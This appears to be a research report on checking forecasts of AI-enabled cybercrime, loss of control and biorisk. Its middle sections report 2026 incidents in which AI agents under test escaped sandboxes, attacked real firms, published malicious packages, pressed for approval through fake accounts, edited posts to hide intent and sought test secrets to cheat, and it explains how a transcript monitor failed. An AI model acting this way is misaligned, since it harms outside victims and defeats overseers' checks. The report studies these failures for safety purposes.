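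Loss data do not yet bear on this, because Chubb's figures stop in December 2025, before these scores, and claims from 2026 will take time to arrive and settle. Anthropic's September report is more recent, and it describes attackers using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more powerful Mythos and Fable classes appear in only one case, which involved distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Their rarity could mean that safeguards and restricted access worked, that attackers found the cheaper models good enough, or that the company missed some misuse.

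Access deserves more attention here than benchmark scores do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, while sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. SaferAI's models estimate the same damage for two systems with equal scores, even if anybody can use one and only selected defenders can use the other.

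Saturation is also a problem because a system can't score above 100%, so the models would estimate the same damage for the AI of April 2026 as for any later, stronger system. Testers have started to build harder tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes one that the testing lab Irregular released in June, which has AI systems carry out offensive tasks such as reaching a restricted network. To use it, SaferAI would have to ask experts what the new scores mean for attackers, and the resulting model would have no track record.

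### Separating AI from everything else

Even an accurate count of losses would not show how much AI contributed to them. An AI developer can see that an attacker used its system but seldom learns what the victim lost. The victim's insurer has that figure but seldom knows which tools the attacker used. Jackson and colleagues add that public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's role, even when other sources have confirmed it. Resilience argues that modellers can check an estimate properly only if one dataset holds both the security measurements behind it and the claims that followed. For AI misuse, developers and insurers would need to match banned accounts with insurance claims. The matched data would still leave out criminals who run freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no developer can see them.

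AI also improves so quickly that losses are hard to compare over time. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete reliably. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled about every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Newer systems have since improved faster than even that trend predicted. Doubling every 4.7 months is a nearly sixfold increase in a year, so a yearly loss total combines attacks made with very different systems. Murray and colleagues recommend recording the best open and the best closed model at each date, since criminals use them in different ways. This helps show which AI was available when losses occurred, but it doesn't identify which AI caused them.

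Improvements in defence also make these models harder to check. If AI doubles attackers' chance of success and better security halves it, losses stay flat. SaferAI's forecast of rising losses would then be wrong, but its estimate of how much AI helps attackers could still be right. A regulator who wants to know next year's losses should count this as a failure, while a company deciding whether to release a more capable system should be slower to do so, because defenders may not keep up next time. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they judged that attackers probably adopt AI faster. But Chubb's American claims fell steeply between 2020 and 2022, which shows how much can change in two years when customers improve their security.

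One way to address this is to compare victims who improve their defences at different speeds. SaferAI expects small operators of critical infrastructure to adopt AI more slowly than attackers do. If AI is strengthening attacks, losses should rise faster among these operators than among firms that update their defences quickly. The comparison is fair only if both groups face similar attackers, which is doubtful for groups as different as water plant operators and shops.

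The baseline for attackers without AI is also getting harder to estimate. SaferAI's estimates rely largely on data from before 2024, which describe current crime less well each year. New data can't easily replace them, because criminals are building AI into their work in ways that outsiders don't notice. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only in experiments, with recruited volunteers working with and without AI. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions for such experiments before they take place, and think these may provide the least noisy check available. The experiments can measure how much AI improves a volunteer's chance of breaking into a system, but not how many people will take up crime because of it.

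### From common losses to catastrophes

If a model passes every test on ordinary ransomware, how much more should we trust a related model of an attack on the power grid?

The answer depends partly on which steps the two kinds of attack share. Attackers in the blackout example had to get into the office network, reach the control systems and then bring the grid down. Criminals break into office networks constantly, so a backtest could check the estimated success rate for the first step, but not for the other two. If the estimated probability of each of those two steps could be three times too high or too low, the annual chance of a blackout, estimated at 1%, could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 9%. The number of criminal attacks also can't be used to estimate how often states will attempt sabotage, because ransomware gangs attack for money, whereas a state may hold back for years and then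 attempt sabotage in a crisis.

The size of losses is harder still, because ordinary attacks contain little information about extreme ones. Suppose the probability that a successful attack costs more than x dollars is:

(100,000 / x)^α

A smaller α makes huge losses more likely. If α is 1.5, about 3 attacks in 100 cost over $1 million, and if it is 1.3, about 5 do. An insurer with 100 claims could hardly tell which value is right. But the chance that an attack costs over $10 billion is one in 32 million if α is 1.5 and one in 3.2 million if it is 1.3. Two models can therefore fit the same claims about equally well and still give probabilities of a catastrophe that differ tenfold. Both models also assume that one formula holds for losses of every size, though data theft and a month-long power outage do damage in quite different ways.

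Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, and note that decision makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss to an average. Such probabilities would also be easier to test in stages. A modeller could predict how many attacks will cost over £10 million, over £100 million and over £1 billion, then compare each prediction with the recorded number. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover belongs in the top group, whether or not AI played a part. It cost £1.9 billion, as much as 19,000 attacks at £100,000 each, largely because so many other businesses depended on one manufacturer. If a model predicted the right number of losses at each of these levels, it would deserve some trust in its estimates for £10 billion losses, and rather less for £100 billion losses.

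A failed ransomware backtest would generalize to unprecedented attacks more readily than a successful one. Ransomware attacks are frequent, experts know them well, and victims sometimes publish their losses. If experts still misjudged AI's effect by a factor of ten, it would be hard to justify relying on the same procedure for attacks none of them has seen.

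## Near misses in tests of AI agents in 2026

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue something their operators don't want and people can't stop them. Unlike cybercrime, it needs no malicious person, and nobody has seen it happen on a catastrophic scale. An AI agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running programs and reading the results. In 2026, several agents under test attacked real companies and people that nobody had told them to attack. These attacks may have completed the first steps of a path to loss of control, so they are candidates for the precursor analysis that nuclear engineers developed.

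### What the agents did

All the serious cases described here happened in tests of hacking skill. In a typical exercise, called capture-the-flag, the agent must break into a practice network and find hidden data. Testers had switched off the usual filters against misuse because they wanted to measure everything the models could do.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), the models were looking for secret information that would let them cheat in the test.

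The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, and the company found a fourth in August. Anthropic had told the agents that they had no internet access, but a partner's test environment was connected by mistake.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes what they found. The table covers the four Anthropic incidents and the most serious sequence of events at AISI.

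| Agent | What it did | Known harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Took passwords and customer data; deleted a user account | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Published a malicious package on a public software registry | 15 outside systems installed it, and the agent entered a security company's database | The registry removed the package within an hour; the session later timed out |
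| Internal research model (Anthropic) | Attacked unrelated systems after its own target shut down | Broke into one of them and downloaded files | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Broke into an outsider's machine after making its own target unreachable | Took passwords, changed settings and read one person's data | The agent used up its computing budget |
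| Claude Mythos 5 (AISI) | Submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to press for its approval | None found | A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI shut down the tests |

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. In a longer analysis in September, Anthropic reported that its agents never pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide evidence. AISI's agent, by contrast, edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless after someone publicly questioned its code.

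### Incidents per run

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which an agent could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about 4 in 100,000, contained an attack on an outside system. But four of the six involved the same model, the same exercise and the same mistaken company, so they are closer to one event than to four independent ones. Counting them as one leaves three incidents, or about 2 in 100,000.

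Counts this small depend heavily on chance. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives 95% confidence intervals of 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000 for the six runs and 0.4 to 6.2 for the three incidents.

AISI's figures are far outside both intervals. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of its 122 runs, or 8%, about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate per run. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. A Poisson interval would be misleading because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

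The gap probably has more to do with the tests than with the models. AISI's exercise was hard, agents had open internet access, and in some runs faulty instructions suggested that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic's 141,006 runs mixed many exercises, models and dates, so BTW Media describes that number as the scope of a review, not a failure rate. If only 1,000 of those runs combined an open connection with a target the agent could not reach, the rate in those runs would be 6 in 1,000, or 141 times the overall rate, and the rate in the rest would be zero.

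The number of incidents is also uncertain because searches can miss some. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the one with the early Opus 4.6. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a rate of little use, since only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to warrant a closer look.

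People who use released models rarely ask for a cyberattack, and those models run with their filters on. Anthropic says its filters would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. The four incidents also involved four different models, which newer ones have since replaced. Siddik concludes that neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's establishes "a recurrence rate".

### Two simulations of the same behaviour

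In a simulation, testers can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like and know exactly how many chances the agent had. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes a simulation that AISI built from 100 invented hacking exercises. Another AI model simulates the outside world, so no real system is at risk. Anthropic built a similar simulation, and four models were tested in both.

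| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 had a much higher percentage than the other models in both simulations, but the two figures for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. This is partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity. Anthropic also warns that its simulation is designed to provoke misbehaviour and that the company doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. A forecast made by multiplying one of these percentages by a number of real tasks would depend mostly on which simulation was used.

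Small changes in the instructions matter almost as much. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) took the ten scenarios most likely to make OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attack and added a sentence that put anything not listed as in scope out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

A model that notices the test may also behave differently. In only 2% of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Newer Anthropic models considered this far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether those models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote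 in its reasoning that its results were fabricated.

### The missing conditional probability

A precursor estimate needs a count of incidents and runs, and the probability that each incident would have grown into a catastrophe. Reactor engineers take that probability from an event tree, but there is no agreed event tree leading from a malicious software package to loss of control. Such a tree would need branches for whether the agent continues after learning that its target is real, whether it gains lasting access to computers and money, whether anyone notices, and whether people can still shut it down.

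The result depends almost entirely on these branches. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of Anthropic's three original incidents had a one in 1,000 chance of growing into a catastrophe. The estimate is then about 2 catastrophes per 100 million runs. If the chance was one in 10 million, the estimate is about 2 per trillion. At a billion such runs a year, the first estimate implies about 20 catastrophes a year and the second about one every 500 years. These estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, while the Poisson interval for the three incidents spans only a factor of 14, so a more precise incident rate would barely narrow the range.

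The last column of the incident table lists what stopped each agent, which is a start on such a tree. An analyst would then ask how often each barrier fails. AISI thought the margin was narrow in several of its cases because it depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. But if the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, the result would have been a compromised software project, and most of the steps leading to a catastrophe would still have had to occur.

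### Replaying an incident

Researchers can use replays to estimate the probabilities of some of the early branches. They restart the model from a saved point in the incident, change part of what it has seen, and run it many times with simulated responses from the outside world. The share of replays in which the model carries on with the behavior from the incident is an estimate of one conditional probability.

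AISI replayed its incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The researchers added to the agent's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, the agent continued the attack in all 25 replays. If the true chance of stopping were above about 11%, this result would occur less than 5% of the time. When asked directly, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced attacks to 3 in 25.

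These replays are strong evidence that, in this situation, Mythos 5 will not necessarily avoid causing harm that it can recognise.

Anthropic replayed the moment when its internal research model identified a real company and stopped. The model stopped within ten further actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the good outcome in the real incident was partly luck. The chance of stopping in a longer run depends on whether each decision to continue is independent of the earlier ones. If every block of ten actions has a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, half of all runs will stop within about 120 actions and 95% within about 530. If instead only the runs that stop early ever stop by themselves, the other 94.5% will continue the attack unless someone intervenes. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

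A related experiment suggests that Mythos 5 was less likely to stop once it had committed to continuing. It stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder of the exercise's limits, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

Replays can test safeguards too. One of Anthropic's monitors reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the software-registry incident, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated, but about 50% when that reasoning was removed. This resembles a common-cause failure in a reactor, because the same mistaken argument accompanied the attack and made the monitor fail. Multiplying the chance that an agent attacks by the monitor's average failure rate would therefore understate the risk.

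OpenAI replayed a small set of its own past episodes with new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about new episodes, because safeguards built after an episode should do well on that episode.

A replay also starts partway through an incident, so the model sees harmful actions that it has apparently already taken, which may make it more likely to continue. Simulated responses may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Most importantly, replays cover only the steps that resemble the incident. They can't show whether an agent that kept going could gain lasting control of anything, because no recorded incident has reached that point.

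### From common behaviour to rare behaviour

Developers can predict how often more ordinary misbehaviour will occur and then check the prediction. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) have a new model continue past user conversations before release. They use the rate of misbehaviour in these continuations to forecast the rate in real use, then compare the forecast with the rate they observe after release.

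*OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a blog post about the method, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is 15 or about 7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly a factor of 10. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time.

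This is evidence of calibration, which few methods in this field can offer, but only for behaviour frequent enough to measure. OpenAI, as quoted by PulseAugur, says other tests remain essential "especially for rare or severe risks". Even if 54,000 simulated tasks contained no catastrophic action, the rate could still be as high as one in 18,000 under the rule of three.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to reach further by extrapolation. For each query in a small sample, they estimate the probability p that the model will give a particular harmful response. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so researchers can often calculate a tiny p without waiting for the reply to appear. They convert each p into a score:

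s = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a threshold s falls roughly in a straight line as s rises. The researchers fit this line to the highest scores in the small sample and extend it to a much larger number of queries.

In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing the harmful response, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Between the two, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line is straight, −ln p will fall by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase in queries.

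| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Chance of the harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

A test with 1,000 queries would probably not show the harmful response, but the fitted line predicts that it would appear in a test with a million. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used for the fit. Most of their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the measured probability. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but too rough to show whether a model is above or below a nearby risk threshold.

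Further beyond the sampled range, the fitted line can be wrong with no sign of it in the sample. Suppose that one query in 10 million puts the model in an unusual situation where it misbehaves half the time. A sample of 1,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of including that situation, so the line will almost certainly look the same whether or not the situation exists. The 2026 incidents may have arisen from situations like this. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Loss of control would also take a long chain of actions, and an accurate forecast of single responses doesn't show how such a chain would continue.

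A model can behave better than its predecessor in common situations but worse in rare ones, as tests of GPT-6 Astra show. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the company's earlier model Sol. In AISI's hacking exercises, Souly and colleagues found that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol. A developer extrapolating from the coding tasks alone would have expected Astra to be safer in the hacking exercises too.

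### Reporting near misses

Aviation has long recorded close calls as well as crashes. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report in confidence, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) used aviation's records as a model for a public database of AI incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) drew on reporting in transport and other industries to propose a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

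Voluntary reports are useful for revealing accident paths that nobody had considered. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records and find intrusions that the victims had missed. But the number of reports also depends on how hard people look for incidents. If two developers each have 20 incidents, and one finds 15 while the other finds 3, the more careful developer will appear five times as dangerous.

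As with reactors, calculating a rate would require compulsory reports, a common cut-off for severity, and the number of runs in which an incident was possible. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases with minimal effects, such as an agent that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Counting such cases could multiply the number of incidents even if the models had not changed. Reports would also have to state which safeguards were on and what stopped the agent.

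Anthropic has said it will set criteria for what it reports and when. It has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. This arrangement is closer to an air accident investigation than to a reporting system. Such an investigation can check whether a developer's account of known incidents is right and may find others, but comparing developers would require the same access to all of them.

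## Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics and a laboratory trial

Attempts to start an epidemic are so rare that modellers can learn little from near misses. Most of their probabilities come from experts, as they did in the US bioterrorism assessments. But researchers can do component validation by testing some of the steps towards an epidemic separately. The largest such test so far measured how much AI helped beginners in a biology laboratory.

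### A milestone that came five years early

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

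Participants then re-estimated the risk, assuming that AI had reached a particular capability by early 2026. One such capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Under that assumption, the median expert estimate was 1.5%, five times the original. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

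Most participants did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The participants therefore failed a test of their forecasts of AI progress. The result does not directly test the 1.5% estimate, because someone can be wrong about when AI will pass a virology test and still be right about the risk of an epidemic once it does. Waiting for 2028 will hardly help, since one year without an epidemic would barely favour 0.3% over 1.5%.

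The experts' answers give some reason to doubt them. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, slightly less than for the test score. Yet that ability is much closer to an actual attack than a good score is. The difference between the medians may be noise, but the experts apparently did not distinguish much between evidence of a dangerous ability and the ability itself. They also thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, an estimate that is equally untested.

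Later in 2025 the institute surveyed another 77 people: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, although this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. By then o3 had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The median may have stayed the same because the two groups were different, because some respondents hadn't heard about o3, or because a milestone seems less alarming once AI has passed it and nothing has happened. Whatever the reason, a modeller can't simply switch to the higher figure when the condition is met.

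### 153 novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of the link between AI's knowledge and harm. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet.

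For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day. Their five tasks used low-risk materials and stood in for parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The AI models ran without their usual filters against dangerous biology questions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

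Before the trial started, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure of success. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have done anything from cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.2.

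The results for single tasks look better for AI. These are the success rates that the trial's organiser, a non-profit, gives in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
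| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session, but with several tasks and two ways of selecting participants for the analysis, one significant result could easily be due to chance. More persuasively, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

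After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to also pool the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect on one task is therefore unlikely, but small effects can compound over a long project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of five independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by 5.8.

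When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual success rates were so low that the trial was too small to detect a difference between the groups reliably. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

### What forecasters expected

The 77 people in the second survey also predicted the trial's result before seeing it. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At a rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million.

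But the two median forecasts imply an uplift of 2.25, the ratio between them. This is inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial refuted the success rates forecasters predicted but not the uplift they implied.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

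Parry and colleagues rank the superforecasters as the most accurate group and the virologists as the least. This ranking holds for the success rates, but the virologists' median forecasts imply a smaller uplift from AI than the superforecasters' do, which is closer to both the raw result and the pooled estimate. With 17 virologists, this may be chance, but a modeller who multiplies a known baseline by AI's effect needs the ratio of success with AI to success without it, and might have done better to ask the virologists.

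Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and reconsidered the risk of a large outbreak. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen each other's forecasts, so the fall and the narrower range of answers in the second round can't be attributed to the trial result alone.

The forecasters also said how the results of a repeat trial with newer AI would change their estimates. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, it would be 1.3%. We can apply the formula used earlier for the slow adoption of AI by criminals, 1 + a(k − 1), where a is the share of the risk that depends on novices' laboratory skill and k is the uplift. Both estimates fit a share of about a third. The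 rest of the risk presumably comes from trained attackers, states and accidents, since the survey's definition included accidental releases.

The trial allows a rough check on the first survey's estimate of 1.5%, because the AI models tested included o3, which had met the survey's condition. If a third of the risk depends on novices, their chance of success would have to rise thirteenfold to raise the total risk fivefold, but the trial's upper limit for that increase is 2.6-fold. Either the experts' estimate was too high for the AI of mid-2025, or they were thinking of other routes, such as help for people who already know biology.

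### How far one trial should move the total

Suppose an attacker has to complete four steps, and a modeller assumes AI doubles the chance of success at two of them, planning and laboratory work.

| Step | Without AI | With AI, as first assumed | With AI, no uplift in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Obtaining materials | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Laboratory work | 5% | 10% | 5% |
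| Release | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| All four | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The total is a product, so halving the factor for any step halves the total. Reducing the uplift at the laboratory step from 2 to 1 does this. But the trial can't correct an error at another step. If the estimated chance of obtaining materials is 20% and the true chance is 2%, the total is still ten times too high after a perfect laboratory trial.

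The last column assumes that a trial has established that AI gives no uplift. A result of "no significant difference" doesn't establish that. To combine a trial with an earlier estimate, a modeller can take a weighted average of the two on a logarithmic scale:

new log uplift = (w₁ × assumed log uplift + w₂ × measured log uplift) / (w₁ + w₂)

Each weight is one divided by the square of that estimate's standard error, so less precise estimates count for less. If the modeller's best guess is an uplift of 2, with a 95% range from 1 to 4, its weight is about 8. The trial's ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, has a weight of about 2.7. The combined uplift is then 1.6, and the total risk falls from 0.4% to 0.32%.

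A trial with ten times as many people and the same success rates would have a weight of about 27, which would lower the uplift to about 1 and the total to about 0.2%. The small trial has a larger effect on an extreme assumption. A modeller who started with an uplift of 4, and a range from 2 to 8, would have to lower the uplift to about 2.7.

Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of updating one of the main advantages of Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each step depends on the others. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide whether the trial measured the quantity in the model.

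The trial measured the uplift only for novices. If half the modelled risk comes from novices and the rest from trained biologists, lowering the novices' uplift from 2 to 1.6 reduces the total risk by 10% instead of 20%. Trained biologists may spot an AI model's mistakes more easily than novices, but may also have less to learn from it. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

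The trial also tested each task separately. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or use the product of one task in the next, so their results can't be used as estimates for the "obtaining materials" row or for a complete project.

The trial also tested the AI of mid-2025. Participants received GPT-5 about two-thirds of the way through and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Both are now several generations old. Righetti notes that four leading models came out during the trial. He proposes running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. This trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and he thinks staff are scarcer than money. His plan also depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do for a model already released for public download.

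### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full trial with 2026 AI, so the forecasters' prediction of a median success rate of 7% with AI in such a trial remains untested. The newer evidence comes from smaller or easier tests.

Novices gain more from AI when the work is on a screen. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval lies just above the one from the laboratory, which ended at 2.62. In the invented chain, this result belongs in the planning row, and a modeller who used it for laboratory work would overstate the total.

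Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus. AISI also found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. Their success alone doesn't show how much AI helped, since five people in the 2025 trial completed the core tasks without it.

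Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning trial. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or a competitor, Kimi K3. Because the sample was small and included one extreme result, Reflection says it can conclude only that neither model offers novices material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, because a small, noisy sample leaves the effect unknown, and a comparison of two AI models can't show how much either helps novices beyond what the internet already offers. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

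Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, provide the most useful new evidence by re-examining participants' notebooks and AI conversations from the earlier trial's DNA task. Participants first had to make a choice that required only a computer, then carry out the work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) finished, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But many had ordered several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 had started the bench work with a plan that could succeed, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

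The AI models had often given the wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If a newer model had led all 60 people who reached this stage to the right plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate assumes that the people who chose wrongly were as good at laboratory work as the others, which is doubtful, but a modeller should still not apply the 2025 result to 2026 without adjusting it.

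### Do such trials overstate or understate the risk?

Righetti writes that nobody knows yet. People who think the trial understated the risk point out that four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although an AI model can often help more when shown what has gone wrong. In Zhang's study, AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use AI well, and other people could build tools that make this easier.

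Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. This is some evidence that more use alone would not have had a large effect. But heavy users weren't necessarily skilled users, and participants who were stuck may have asked more questions.

Robots could also do some of the laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. A trial of novices doing laboratory work by hand can't measure the risk from attackers who use robots instead. Those attackers would still need access to a robot, and assembling DNA is only a small part of a complete project.

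The trial may have overstated the risk because participants had a laboratory with equipment, materials and safety staff, and had no need to hide. A real novice would have none of these advantages, so the 5% success rate is probably too high for an attacker working for eight weeks. Because both groups had these advantages, they affect the success rate much more than the ratio between the groups. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, which the trial's rules prohibited.

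The missing filters could have inflated the ratio, because ordinary users might not get the same answers from an AI model with filters. But in Zhang's study, where safeguards were in place, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information.

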